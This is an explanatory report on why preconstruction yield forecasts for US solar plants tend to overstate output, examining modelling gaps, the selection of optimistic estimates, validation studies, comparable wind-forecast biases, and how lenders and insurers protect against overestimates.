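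The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) found a median decline of 0.75% a year. As it explained in the 2022 *Solar Risk Assessment*, it collected data from nearly 19,000 inverters and based the figure on the 4,915 that passed its quality checks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Clearer Picture of U.S. Solar Power Performance* describes this as the first estimate that represents the whole US fleet. The figure is lower than Bolinger and colleagues' 1.2% partly because NREL could separate breakdowns from gradual decline. An analyst who combined the 1.2% with a full correction for availability would count some breakdowns twice.

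After twenty years, a plant that loses 0.75% of its output each year produces about 5% less than one that loses 0.5%, and a plant that loses 1.2% produces about 13% less.

Simple ageing calculations can also make an estimate too low. Suppose the panels could supply 130 MW at noon but the inverters can deliver at most 100 MW. If the panels decline by 10%, they can still supply 117 MW, so the plant's noon output stays at 100 MW. Deducting a flat percentage from the whole plant's output ignores this. Solargis, which sells solar data and software, estimates that this method can understate output by as much as 3.6%.

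### Can these effects explain the whole shortfall?

| Effect | Typical overstatement of output | Can the error go the other way? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping within the hour | 0.7 to 1.9% at a capacity ratio of 1.4 | No |
| Uneven ground modelled as flat | 2.1% (median), over 6% at the worst sites | Yes, on some south-facing slopes |
| Panels turned away from strong wind | 0.05% (median), up to 0.5% | Hardly |
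| Availability assumed at 99% | 0.8% (median), 1.3% (average) | Yes, but by no more than 1% |
| Ageing assumed at 0.5% a year | 0.25 to 0.7 points for each year of age | Yes, at plants with heavy clipping |

If forecasts overstate yield by 1.5% for clipping, 2.1% for terrain, 0.05% for wind and 1.3% for availability, the combined overstatement is 4.9%. Ageing at NREL's rate would raise it to almost 6% by the fifth year, close to the 6.3% average shortfall in kWh Analytics' 2020 index. Missing physics and outdated assumptions could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall.

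The total depends heavily on the loss from terrain, however, which DNV measured only at plants with trackers. In kWh Analytics' 2022 index, plants with fixed panels fell just as far short of their forecasts as plants with trackers. Either other losses were larger at the fixed plants, or terrain contributes less across the fleet than it did at DNV's sites.

### Why likely inputs give an unlikely output

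An estimate can be too high even if the engineer includes every effect and enters the most likely value for each. Suppose a plant faces ten independent problems, each with a 30% chance of occurring and reducing output by 1%. Each problem is more likely not to occur, so a model that uses the most likely values assumes none will. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The median number of problems is three, so the true P50 is about 3% below the model's estimate.

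Many solar inputs are lopsided in this way. Availability cannot rise above 100%, but a failed transformer can take it far below 99%. Clipping also makes the output lopsided when the inputs are not. If sunshine is 5% stronger than expected, a plant already at its inverter limit produces no more energy, but 5% less sunshine may bring its output below the limit. In a simulation by Blakesley et al., a plant with fixed panels and a capacity ratio of 1.6 at a very sunny site produced about 65% of its energy while clipping. A dull year can therefore lower such a plant's output much more than a bright year can raise it.

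Chaudhari and colleagues propose replacing single values with ranges and calculating the spread of possible outputs. In one example, the nominal estimate already deducted 4% for curtailment, but adding uncertainty about curtailment still increased the gap between the nominal estimate and the P50 over the plant's life from 5% to 6.2%. They also tried several ranges for the ageing rate, all with the same most likely value, and the gap depended on how lopsided the range was. These results come from models and depend on the ranges the analyst chooses, so they show that the gap can be large but not how large it is in the US fleet.

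Bolinger and colleagues remark that a solar plant has many reasons to produce less than an ideal model of it predicts, and few reasons to produce much more. So when an engineer leaves something out of a model of a well-run plant, the missing item is usually a loss, and leaving it out makes the estimate too high.

### Who gains from a high estimate

A developer who plans to sell a project gets a better price if the buyer expects more output. Jonathan Fort of SunSystem Technology, which manages and maintains solar plants, said in Reuters Events' *Early solar project checks key to cutting yield losses* that such developers have "an inherent motivation to paint the rosiest picture". His examples include using the most favourable nearby weather station and assuming too little dirt on the panels or too little downtime.

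Matsui also criticizes the independent engineers, comparing them in an interview with pv magazine (2020) to the big credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Matsui argues that engineers hired by developers likewise have a motive to give high estimates, because high estimates win them business.

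The comparison fits best where the developer hires the engineer and can easily choose another. It fits less well where the engineer reviews the project for a lender, who could lose money if the estimate is too high. A plant's meter will also expose a persistent error, whereas a rating may go untested for years. But this only holds the engineer to account if someone compares the plant's output with the estimate. In *Missing production forecasts may damage US solar industry’s reputation with investors* (Kenning, 2023), Jason Kaminsky of kWh Analytics says that developers have often sold the plant or handed it to an asset manager before the results come in, so they are slow to hear of a shortfall.

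Buyers do not always challenge high estimates. pv magazine describes a seller's market in which buyers had to compete for the best projects. Kaminsky doubts that anyone acts in bad faith, but thinks people are more comfortable with high numbers that support the returns they hope for. An investor who lowered the estimate might decide the purchase no longer made sense, and a rival with a higher estimate would then get the project.

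The best direct evidence of selection comes from the choice of sunshine data. Datasets for the same location can differ by up to 10% a year. In the REGlobal excerpt, DNV reports that the financial models of commercial-scale projects, typically 50 kilowatts to 5 MW, used sunshine figures 2.0% above the site's long-term average. For the middle half of the projects, the excess ranged from 1.2% to 5.2%. If developers had chosen datasets without regard to the result, about half of the projects should have used figures that were too low. DNV calls deliberately choosing a favorable dataset "irradiance shopping", but cautions that relying on one dataset, or having many projects in one region, could produce the same pattern by accident.

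### Choosing the highest of three honest estimates

Choosing among estimates can create a bias even when every engineer is honest. Dumoulin-Smith reports that developers often consult several engineers, whose estimates differ by about 3%. Suppose three engineers estimate the same plant's P50, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose also that the developer uses the highest estimate.

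The average gap between two of the estimates is 2*σ*/√π, or 1.13*σ*. Three estimates form three pairs, so the three gaps add up to 3.39*σ* on average. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates equals the other two gaps put together, so it must be half of that total, or 1.69*σ*. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the highest estimate is on average as far above the truth as the lowest is below it:

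Average error of the highest of three estimates = 1.69*σ* ÷ 2 ≈ 0.85*σ*

If *σ* is 3%, the chosen estimate is about 2.5% too high on average, even though each engineer's estimates are unbiased. The average excess is 1.7% with two engineers and 3.5% with five.

The real effect is probably smaller, because engineers share many inputs. PV Tech's *‘A troubling reality’* notes that the industry uses the same software tools and engineering firms. If all three engineers use the same sunshine data, an error in the data raises or lowers all three estimates together, without creating differences for the developer to choose between. With a correlation *ρ* between the engineers' errors, the selection effect becomes 0.85*σ*√(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, the effect drops from 2.5% to 1.3%. If Dumoulin-Smith's 3% describes the gap between the highest and lowest of three estimates, the effect is half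 the gap, or 1.5%.

Shared inputs do not make the estimates more accurate. If every engineer uses an hourly model, all three estimates contain the clipping error, and the selection effect adds to it.

Competition between developers selects estimates in the same way. When several companies bid for a project, the one that expects the most output can afford to offer the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. If five bidders each used the highest of three independent estimates, and the bidder with the highest figure always won, the winning estimate would be the highest of fifteen and, with a *σ* of 3%, about 5% too high. Bids also depend on equipment prices, borrowing costs and profit margins, and the estimates are not independent, so 5% is closer to an upper limit than to a likely value.

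### Evidence for each explanation

The engineers base their case mainly on detailed comparisons of their own estimates with actual output. After adjusting for curtailment and availability at 13 projects, DNV attributed most of the remaining shortfall to terrain and errors from hourly data. DNV's *Addendum to the 2019 Solar Energy Assessment Validation Study* had already identified these two causes, along with wind.

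Even a single firm's estimates are subject to some selection. A project is more likely to attract financing if its estimate is high, and only built projects have output to compare with their estimates. DNV may also have been more likely to keep an assignment when its estimate was higher than a competitor's. Its sample could therefore contain a higher share of overestimates than the full set of estimates its engineers produced.

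Bolinger and colleagues' 2022 study provides a more neutral test because the researchers modelled the plants themselves and had no commercial stake in the result. Output in the first full year was below their model's estimate at 61% of plants, with a median difference of 2.1%. They suspected that errors in the model contributed as much to the gap as underperformance by the plants. A bias of around 2% can therefore arise without commercial pressure. The 2020 study is weaker evidence for this, since its smaller and older group of plants generally met first-year expectations.

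The 2.1% can serve as a rough baseline for the 6.3% shortfall against financed estimates. The 6.3% also includes excess ageing, which would add about 2 points after three years if output fell by 1.2% a year instead of 0.5%. Subtracting the baseline and the ageing leaves about 2 points, which is close to both the calculated selection effect and DNV's 2.0% for optimistic sunshine assumptions. But the 2.1% and 6.3% cover different plants, and one is a median while the other is an average, so the remainder could easily be zero or twice as large.

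The trend over time fits both modelling errors and commercial pressure. Newer plants have higher capacity ratios and more often stand on uneven ground, which would increase the modelling errors. But kWh Analytics also reports that members of an industry panel described a gradual shift to aggressive assumptions as solar matured. The regional pattern is more informative, because clipping and terrain losses should be worst in cloudy or hilly areas, yet kWh Analytics' 2021 index found the largest shortfall in the Southwest. Modelling errors are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although curtailment or poor availability could explain the pattern just as well as commercial pressure.

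Chawla's test of current methods cannot settle the question because it used the same sunshine data on both sides of the comparison, which, as Chawla acknowledges, removes the effect of choosing a particular dataset. An engineer's model could pass such a test perfectly while developers continued to finance plants on assumptions that overstate sunshine.

The kWh Analytics review of almost 9 GW of planned projects in 2021 covered estimates in commercial use. It judged 85% of the P50s too high, and a third of them exceeded the company's own model by 5 to 10%. That model is based on the output of existing plants, so the comparison does not separate the effects of missing physics, optimistic inputs and selection.

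To separate the causes, researchers would need every estimate a developer obtained for a project, including the rejected ones, with the sunshine data and loss assumptions behind each. If the chosen estimates missed by more than the rejected ones, the difference would measure the effect of selection. Researchers could also check whether the same engineering firm gives higher figures when a developer pays than when a lender does. None of the published comparisons includes the rejected estimates or identifies who paid for each estimate.

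## How engineers corrected their models, and whether the shortfall closed

Engineers could correct their own models without settling how much developers' choices had contributed to the shortfall. In 2021 DNV reported that its revised method came within 1% of actual output, and in 2024 the consultancy Natural Power reported a similar result. The closest matches came from tests that excluded curtailment and downtime, which owners still have to account for. In May 2026, EPRI still put the US shortfall at 5 to 8%, although most of the plants included in that figure predate the corrections.

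### The correction cycle

The engineer compares a plant's output with its estimate, attributes the difference to causes, adds any missing losses to the model, and reruns the estimate. Suppose the estimate was 100 GWh and the plant produced 95 GWh, after adjustments for weather, curtailment and downtime. The engineer uses a ground survey to calculate that uneven terrain reduces output by 2%, and one-minute sunshine data to calculate that clipping within the hour reduces it by another 1%. The new estimate is 100 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0 GWh. The performance index rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and the engineer looks for the cause of the remaining 2% shortfall in the next round.

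An engineer who adds losses until the gap closes can reach the right total for the wrong reasons. If the missing 5 GWh was due to an unrecorded breakdown, exaggerating the terrain loss would make the model fit this plant but underestimate the next plant's output. Engineers can reduce this risk by calculating each loss from separate evidence, such as the ground survey, and by testing the revised model on plants that weren't used to revise it.

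### DNV's revisions

After its 2019 study, DNV added three losses to its method: shading on uneven ground, clipping within the hour, and panels turned away from strong wind. It published two more comparisons using the new method.

| Comparison | Projects | Method | Adjusted for | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 study | 39 | Original estimates | Sunshine | 3.1% below estimate |
| 2021 addendum | A larger, more varied set | Three losses added | Sunshine | 0.8% below estimate |
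| 2021 study | 13 with detailed records | Three losses added | Sunshine, curtailment and availability | 0.3% above estimate |

The drop from 3.1% to 0.8% is about as large as expected, since DNV had estimated the terrain loss alone at 2.1% for its typical tracker site. But DNV also expanded the dataset between the two comparisons, so the new plants may account for some of the improvement.

The last two rows cover different plants and use different adjustments, so the change from 0.8% below to 0.3% above does not measure a further improvement in the model. DNV attributes an appreciable part of the remaining shortfall at the 13 projects to curtailment and availability. The projects' owners therefore probably still received less energy than the revised estimates predicted.

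The median is also imprecise because it comes from only 13 plants. If results typically vary by 2 to 4% from plant to plant, the median is uncertain by about 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a model that has no bias or one whose forecasts are still 1% too high.

DNV calculated its terrain loss from simulations rather than from the size of the gap, which makes the correction more credible. But it did not test the result on new plants, since the 13 projects were a subset of those it had already studied. DNV's later *Addendum to the 2021 Solar Energy Assessment Validation for Utility Scale Projects* repeated the exercise for 12 projects, replacing PVsyst with SolarFarmer, a program DNV sells. Solcast, a DNV company, lists that study among the evidence for the program on its page *SOLARFARMER MODEL VALIDATION* and calls the results "finance-ready".

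### Natural Power's hindcasts

A hindcast is an estimate made with today's methods for a plant that is already running, using only information available before construction. Chawla, who heads engineering at Natural Power, describes hindcasts for ten US plants in eight states, which opened between 2016 and 2021 and have a total capacity of 1.7 GW. Other firms had been the plants' independent engineers, so Natural Power was not defending estimates it had given to lenders.

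Natural Power's engineers modelled each plant with the same three losses DNV had added. To estimate each plant's actual output in an ordinary year, they used about 36 project-years of monthly operating reports to work out how output varied with sunshine, then applied that relationship to the site's average sunshine. They adjusted both the hindcast and the actual figure to assume 100% availability and no curtailment.

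The hindcasts ranged from 3.4% too low to 2.4% too high. The median was 0.2% too low and the average 0.4% too low.

Ten plants are a small sample, but their results are close together. The ten values span 5.8 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9%. The average error is therefore between roughly 1.7% too low and 1% too high, with 95% confidence. If the ten plants are typical, this rules out a 3% bias in the part of the calculation that Natural Power tested. Chawla calls the plants representative, but does not explain how the firm chose them or whether its modellers could see the output data while they worked.

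The study also doesn't report how far off the original estimates were for the same ten plants. Those estimates might have been 5% too high or nearly right, so the hindcasts show that the current method works on these plants but not how much it improves on the old one.

Giacchino, Soderlund and colleagues at the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy also compared their estimates with recent output at five projects. They argue that validation must continue because plant designs, equipment and sites have changed so much over the past decade. The same concern applies to every hindcast, because a method that fits a 2016 plant on level ground may miss a loss that matters for a 2026 plant on a hillside.

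### What the hindcasts leave out

Setting availability to 100% on both sides makes sense for testing a model of sunshine, panels and inverters, but it means the hindcast cannot reveal a wrong availability assumption. Natural Power found an average availability of 97.7% in its separate set of 68 plants. At that average, an otherwise correct estimate that assumes the customary 99% would be about 1.3% too high, and the hindcast would show no error.

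Chawla grouped the plants by maintenance contractor and found averages from 90.6% to 98.7%. No contractor reached 99%, so a few bad firms don't explain the overall average. Some contractors looked after only a few plants, which makes the ranking unreliable. Chawla recommends replacing the 99% assumption with the record of the chosen equipment and contractor, which engineers can do as easily as they added the terrain loss.

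The comparison also does not test the choice of sunshine data, and the hindcasts test ageing only partly. The plants had an average of 3.6 years of data, so if the records start when the plants opened, their midpoint is less than two years into operation. The engineers adjusted both figures to 2023 using the usual decline of 0.5% a year. A faster decline in the tenth or twentieth year could not show up in the hindcasts.

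The table adds up these omissions, taking the sunshine figure from DNV's findings on commercial-scale projects and the ageing rate from NREL.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Average error of Natural Power's hindcasts | 0.4% too low |
| Availability assumed at 99% instead of 97.7% | 1.3% too high |
| Sunshine data above the site's average | 2.0% too high |
| Ageing assumed at 0.5% a year instead of 0.75%, by the fifth year | 1.0% too high |
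| Total, before curtailment | About 4% too high |

The total is only an illustration, because the sunshine figure comes from smaller projects and may be too high for large ones. But it shows that a firm can truthfully report a bias near zero while the owners of similar plants see a shortfall of 4%, plus any losses from curtailment. A hindcast also can't detect the bias that arises when developers pick the highest of several estimates.

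### Blind tests

In a blind test, modellers cannot adjust a model until it fits the measured output, because they do not see that output. The organiser gives them a plant's design and weather data, then compares their predictions with the measurements. Theristis, Hobbs and colleagues ran a blind test of both the models and the modellers' skill.

*Feature Review of Photovoltaic Modeling Software Utilizing Blind Performance Assessment* (Deville, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared seven commercially used programs, including PVsyst and SolarFarmer. Sandia National Laboratories led the study, which was the first blind comparison to name the programs. The organisations behind the programs submitted their own predictions. According to pv magazine, the study used a year of data from a 15.4-kilowatt test system in Albuquerque and a 14.5-megawatt plant in Germany. Sandia withheld details of the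 measuring instruments and did not rank the programs.

The programs' errors in yearly output differed from the group's average error by up to 2.5% at the small system and 6.0% at the large one. Deville and colleagues attribute the differences to both the software and its users' choices. A near-zero bias at DNV or Natural Power is therefore weak evidence about estimates from a firm that uses a different program or makes different choices.

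The 6.0% measures disagreement between programs rather than bias. If three programs overestimated output by 4, 5 and 6%, their average error would be 5%, and they would differ from it by at most 1 point. The measure therefore misses any error that all the programs share. The test also left out conditions that caused much of the US shortfall. Both systems had fixed panels, so there was no tracker shading on uneven ground, and the data came at intervals shorter than an hour, which reduces the clipping error. The modellers all received the same weather data, so they could not pick a favourable set.

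DNV discovered a mistake in its entry after publication. *What Sandia's 2025 validation study demonstrates about terrain inputs and modelling discipline*, by DNV, explains that SolarFarmer's prediction of sunshine on the Albuquerque panels lagged about six minutes behind the others. Sandia had not supplied a terrain map. Six of the teams assumed flat ground, but DNV's team used a global elevation dataset with a resolution of about 30 metres, which wrongly gave the site a gentle slope. SolarFarmer then tilted the panels slightly to the west.

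When DNV reran the case on flat ground, the lag disappeared. But it declined to offer the new run as a replacement result, because the test was meant to include the choices people make before they know the answer. In its words, "retrofitting inputs after seeing the published results would undermine that".

The same reasoning limits what DNV's 2021 revisions can prove. The company already knew that its estimates had been too high when it looked for missing losses and reran them. This was a good way to find out what had gone wrong, as was the flat-ground run in Albuquerque, but forecasting the output of a plant that hasn't started operating is a much harder test.

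### EPRI's benchmark and its sources

Fregosi gave the 5 to 8% figure in May 2026, but his sources are older: the four kWh Analytics assessments from 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2025, an EPRI modelling guide from 2022, and NREL fleet data from 2021. Even the 2025 assessment, which gave the 8.6% figure, uses output data that end in 2023. A plant financed at the end of 2021, after DNV had published its corrections, would hardly have started running by then. The 5 to 8% figure therefore mainly measures how far off the old estimates were, and it would be much the same whether or not the new ones were accurate.

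EPRI's own measurements are more useful for judging the assumptions engineers make today. Its benchmarking tool, SUPER, combines the inverter readings with satellite weather data and applies the same quality checks to every plant. It calculates what each plant could have produced under ideal conditions, then divides the gap between that figure and actual output into categories such as clipping, curtailment and inverter downtime. Owners can then compare their plants with an anonymous database.

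Inverter downtime reduced the plants' output by 3.3% in EPRI's middle case. Even the lowest case, 1.8%, exceeds the usual 1% deduction for all downtime. EPRI's figure for ageing, a decline of 0.7% a year, is close to NREL's 0.75%. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.3% to 1.0% a year.

EPRI also has early results on trackers, which were working properly about 90 to 95% of the time at the typical plant. The percentage of energy lost is smaller than the percentage of time the trackers weren't working properly, because a stuck panel still produces electricity, though less than at the right angle.

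The tool does not compare output with the P50, so EPRI's data cannot confirm the 5 to 8% figure. But they do support the view that an estimate that assumes 99% availability and 0.5% ageing is still too high, even if its terrain and clipping losses are right.

### Wind estimates after an earlier reform

Wind farms also rely on P50 and P90 estimates from consultants. The wind industry started correcting these about a decade before solar, improving its methods for assessing wind at a site around 2011. In *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production* (2026), Hammond and Simley of NREL, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, examined how the estimates had performed. Six owners gave them monthly records for 94 wind plants in six countries, mostly in the US, along with 115 estimates by at least 19 consultants.

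They added curtailed energy back to the measured output, but not the energy lost to downtime. After adjusting each plant's output to long-term wind conditions, they found that the estimates had been 6.6 to 7.4% too high on average, depending on which plants and years they included. These are the final figures, published in April 2026; the range in the Hammond and Simley preprint from September 2025 was 6.5 to 6.9%.

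The average error was 7.4% for all plants and 6.6% for those that opened in 2011 or later. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the study provides no clear evidence that the reforms reduced the bias. Hammond and Simley also found no meaningful difference between consultants, which suggests that the cause is in methods or incentives they share. Wind farms built nearby after the estimate slow the wind and may explain part of the shortfall, but the study did not measure this effect.

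The stated probabilities were also wrong. On average, plants had only about a 22% chance of exceeding their stated P50, which should have been a 50% chance. For long-term output, they exceeded the stated P90 in about two-thirds of the simulated outcomes instead of 90%. The consultants had estimated long-term uncertainty at 7.5% on average, but the actual errors had a standard deviation of 11.4 to 13.1%.

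A rough calculation with the bell curve separates the effects of bias and scatter. With a stated uncertainty of 7.5%, the P90 is 9.6% below the P50. If the true median is 7% below the stated P50 and the scatter is as stated, the chance of exceeding the P90 falls from 90% to about 64%. If the median is right but the scatter is 12%, the chance falls only to about 79%. Most of the error in the P90 therefore came from the bias, and widening the range of outcomes would not have corrected it.

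An earlier review of wind estimates, published by Lee and Fields in 2021, put the remaining bias at only 1 to 2% and found that it was shrinking. When a reviewer raised the discrepancy, Hammond and Simley replied that the two figures were not comparable and that most of the results combined in the review had not been peer reviewed. The review's sources included conference presentations and white papers from industry, much like the documents that now report almost no bias in solar estimates.

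The study's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the analysis, and it covers only plants whose owners agreed to share data. Hammond and Simley also removed months with exceptionally high losses, typically 4 to 16 months per plant. A reviewer objected that such months often recur, and the researchers conceded that removing them all was not completely fair. Including them would probably have made the shortfall larger.

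Wind is harder to predict than sunshine, so the 7% figure does not apply to solar. But the comparison shows that an industry can improve its methods and report a small remaining error while owners' records still show a large one.

### Plants financed since the corrections

There is little evidence on newer solar plants. Elser's data for Wells Fargo still showed a bias in 2024. In 2021, kWh Analytics reviewed planned projects and judged most P50s too high. That review came too early to show whether other engineers would adopt DNV's changes, but it suggests that high estimates were still in circulation when the corrections came out.

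Early output data are also inconclusive. PV Tech's *US solar assets ‘are not meeting performance expectations’, kWh Analytics says* reports that plants built in 2021 did slightly better than those built in 2020. Most plants that opened in 2021 would have had their estimates before DNV published its addendum, so the improvement probably had other causes. The article also says that plants built after 2015 missed their P50s in their first year and hardly improved afterwards, so start-up problems do not explain their shortfall.

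Engineers are still finding losses that the models leave out. In the 2026 assessment from kWh Analytics, the tracker manufacturer Array Technologies states that hourly wind data understate the loss from protective tilting by up to 4%. DNV had estimated that entire loss at 0.05% for a typical site. Array's figure is a maximum, and the company sells trackers, but the mechanism resembles clipping because an hourly average can hide the gusts that make the panels turn. Other articles attribute losses of more than 2% to twisting trackers and 5% to fungus on panels in the humid subtropical US. A model that matched its test plants in 2021 could still miss such losses at other plants.

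DNV's *SolarFarmer* (2026) describes a larger test, with 24 plants in 11 countries across southern Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The plants have a combined 83 years of operation, an average of about three and a half years each. The test cannot show whether US investors' shortfall has closed, because none of the plants is in the US and the comparison accounts for weather, ageing and operating constraints.

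Answering that question requires US plants with a corrected estimate, completed financing and some years of output. For DNV's first study, in 2019, Jog and colleagues still had only 39 projects with short records for testing methods from after 2014. At the same pace, a similarly limited test of the 2021 methods would be possible around 2026.

Fifty plants would be enough to tell a 6% shortfall from none, provided they do not all share an error in their weather data. If the results in kWh Analytics' 2020 index follow a bell curve, their spread corresponds to a standard deviation of around 7.4%. The average shortfall across 50 plants would then be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

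The assumed ageing rate takes longer to check. A plant that declines by 0.75% a year instead of the assumed 0.5% falls only 1 point behind its estimate in four years, and reaches the 2-point margin only after eight. Analysts could detect the difference sooner by comparing each plant with its own earlier output, because lasting differences between plants wouldn't affect that comparison.

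## How lenders and insurers allow for a forecast that may be too high

Banks have to lend against new estimates before anyone can check them. They leave a margin between the cash a plant is expected to earn and its debt payments, and some also reduce the forecast before using it. Some owners buy insurance against low output. A lender with these protections can be repaid in full even if the P50 is several per cent too high, but the owners may still earn far less than they expected.

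### How a bank sizes the loan

The coverage ratio is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. According to Elser, US lenders typically require a ratio of about 1.3 at the P50 and at least 1.0 at the one-year P99. The loan must pass both tests, so the stricter one determines its size. With the usual gap between P50 and P99, the P50 test is stricter.

Suppose the plant with a P50 of 100 GWh, a standard deviation of 6 GWh and a P99 of 86.0 GWh sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), costs $1.0m a year to run and has no tax equity investors. At P50 it earns $4.0m and has $3.0m left after costs, so the P50 test limits the yearly debt payment to $2.31m. At P99 it has $2.44m left, all of which could go to debt under the P99 test. The bank sizes the loan for the lower of the two payments, $2.31m.

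The table shows what happens if the plant's true median output is 94 GWh, with the same spread.

| | Median as forecast (100 GWh) | True median 94 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after running costs | $3.00m | $2.76m |
| Debt payment | $2.31m | $2.31m |
| Coverage ratio | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Left for the owners | $0.69m | $0.45m |
| Chance of reaching the forecast P50 in a year | 50% | 16% |
| Chance of missing the forecast P99 in a year | 1% | 9% |
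| Chance that the year's cash does not cover the payment | 0.2% | 3% |

Output is 6% lower, but cash falls by 8% because running costs stay the same, and the owners' share falls by 35% because the debt payment doesn't change either. The year's cash still covers the debt payment in 97% of years. However, even without bad weather, the lower output removes a third of the margin above 1.0 in the ratio of cash to debt payment.

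The owners' loss can be larger when a plant sells its power for less. Srinivasan's *US solar asset underperformance and the impact on equity investors* describes a 100 MW plant in California that sells at $35 per MWh and produces 92% of its P50. Its owners receive 60% less cash than forecast.

A low power price also weakens the lender's protection. In its 2021 *Solar Risk Assessment*, kWh Analytics modelled a plant that sells power at $30 per MWh and spends $13 per MWh on running costs. If the loan is sized so that cash flow at P50 output is 1.30 times the payments, the plant needs 87% of its P50 output to make them, while the plant in the table needs 83%. If the same 6% error and spread applied to this plant, it would fall short in about 12% of years, compared with 3% for the plant in the table.

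Lenders do not seem to have raised the ratio in response to the reported shortfalls. *New product* (Matsui, Kaminsky and Blanton, 2016) gave a range of 1.3 to 1.4 for solar. In projectfinance.law's *Cost Of Capital* (2026), Beth Waters of the Japanese bank MUFG put it at 1.25 to 1.30, unchanged from the year before. Lenders may have accepted a thinner margin for other reasons, including competition for loans.

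Lenders ask for a higher debt service coverage ratio where output is harder to predict. Waters gave 1.35 to 1.40 for wind. *Unreliable output forecasts* (Martin, 2021) reports that only 24% of the wind projects rated by Fitch came within 5% of their forecasts or exceeded them, compared with 73% of solar projects.

MUFG also checks that a plant producing its P90 output could repay the whole loan before its power contract ends, if all spare cash went to the lender. A 6% bias would not necessarily cause a plant to fail this test. In the example, the true median of 94 GWh is above the forecast P90 of 92.3 GWh.

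### How often plants miss their P99

In its 2019 *Solar Risk Assessment*, kWh Analytics estimated from data on more than 200,000 US solar projects that output fell below the one-year P99 in 6.3% of cases, rather than the 1% that a P99 implies. The data include home rooftop systems, so the figure is not specific to large plants.

In the example, a miss rate of 6.3% would result from either a P50 about 5% too high with the spread unchanged, or a correct P50 with a standard deviation of 9 GWh instead of 6. The miss rate alone does not show which error occurred, and kWh Analytics partly blamed P99 figures that allowed only for poor sunshine.

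The company also estimated how often loans would run into trouble. If a loan's payment equals the cash available at P99, the plant fails to cover it whenever output drops below that level. The chance of this happening at least once in seven years is:

1 − (1 − 0.063)⁷ ≈ 37%

If the P99 were accurate, the chance of a breach would be about 7%. For a loan sized at 1.25 times P50, kWh Analytics put the chance at 45%. A breach does not necessarily lead to default, because a borrower can often cover a bad year from reserves or other credit support.

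The 37% figure is based on the assumption that a plant that misses its P99 one year is no more likely to miss it the next. But many causes of a shortfall persist from year to year, such as uneven terrain or an overestimate of average sunshine. kWh Analytics reported in 2021 that one project in eight stayed below its P99 over several years, and in 2022 that one in seven did.

If the same 6.3% of plants missed their P99 every year and no others did, only 6.3% of the loans would have a breach within seven years, but the plants behind those loans would fall short in all seven. The true share of loans with a breach is probably between 6.3% and 37%. Reserves are less useful against a lasting shortfall, because they run out.

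Later editions of the assessment reported much higher miss rates. In the extract published by REGlobal, plants missed their P99 in one year in six and their P90 in more than one in three. The jump in the P99 miss rate, from 6.3% to about 17% within a year, is too large to blame on worse forecasting alone. According to the same extract, sunshine in parts of North America was 5 to 7% below average in both 2018 and 2019. That would push many plants below their P99 even if their estimates were sound.

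Lenders had suffered little from these misses by 2021, when kWh Analytics wrote that borrowers had disclosed only a limited number of material defaults. It expected more defaults among newer loans because power prices had fallen faster than running costs.

### What Wells Fargo found in its own projects

In May 2024 Elser, a director in the bank's renewable energy finance group, presented results for 32 solar projects. These results provide a check on the shortfall because they come from outside kWh Analytics' database and from a company that finances plants instead of insuring their output.

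McIntosh reports in *Tackling uncertainty in energy yield forecasts* that output averaged 6.5% below forecast after adjusting for curtailment, and 3.6% below after also adjusting availability to 99%. The difference implies that the equipment was available only about 96% of the time.

The 6.5% shortfall is close to the 6.3% in kWh Analytics' 2020 index. However, Chaudhari and colleagues, who reuse the bank's results, label them as not weather-adjusted, so a few unusually cloudy years could have increased the shortfall. Chance differences between plants are a less likely explanation. If results vary as widely as in the 2020 index, the average for 32 projects is accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points, and even the 3.6% shortfall is larger than that.

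Elser concludes that a significant bias remains even after the engineers' recent adjustments for clipping, terrain and availability, but does not say how large it is. Typical losses of 2.1% for terrain and 1.5% for clipping could together account for the entire 3.6% shortfall that remains after the availability adjustment. The conclusion therefore depends on how many of the 32 estimates already included these losses, which Elser does not report.

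The presentation also concludes that engineers' uncertainty ranges tend to be too narrow. Engineers often leave out uncertainty about availability and ageing, and Elser describes their P99 figures as "trending optimistic". McIntosh adds that ten of the 32 projects performed at about their P90 level, when only about three should have, and takes this as a sign that the ranges are too narrow. But bias alone could explain most of the excess. If P50s are 3.6% too high and the standard deviation is 6%, about eight of 32 plants would fall below their P90s even with ranges of the right width.

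McIntosh cites other comparisons that are better evidence that forecast ranges are too narrow. At ten Australian projects, the P90 level of actual output was 11.3% below the median, but half of the forecasts had put it no more than 6% below. The engineering firm Luminate studied 29 projects and found that output was about 3% or more below the median at seven of them and that far above it at only one. A symmetrical bell curve would understate the risk of poor results at such plants.

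Wider ranges would not necessarily make loans smaller. In the 100 GWh example, raising *s* from 6% to 7% lowers the P99 from 86.0 to 83.7 GWh, but the payment stays at $2.31m because the P50 test is still the stricter one. The P99 test becomes stricter only when *s* exceeds about 7.4%. This supports Elser's view that lenders need an accurate P50 before a better estimate of uncertainty can help them.

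### Haircuts and other protections

Elser says engineers' results are generally inadequate on their own, so lenders also use sensitivity cases, haircuts, parallel assessments and structural protections. A sensitivity case recalculates the plant's finances with lower output, and a parallel assessment is a second estimate to compare with the engineer's. Structural protections are terms in the financing agreement that keep cash available for the lender when output is low.

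A haircut can be a percentage deducted from the forecast. McIntosh gives the example of a user who takes 2% off the P50 and 4% off the P90. For the 100 GWh plant, a 2% haircut reduces the yearly payment to $2.25m. If the true median is 94 GWh, coverage is then 1.23, compared with 1.20 without the haircut. A 6% haircut would restore coverage to 1.30. But if the original P50 was right, the 6% haircut would reduce the loan by 8% unnecessarily.

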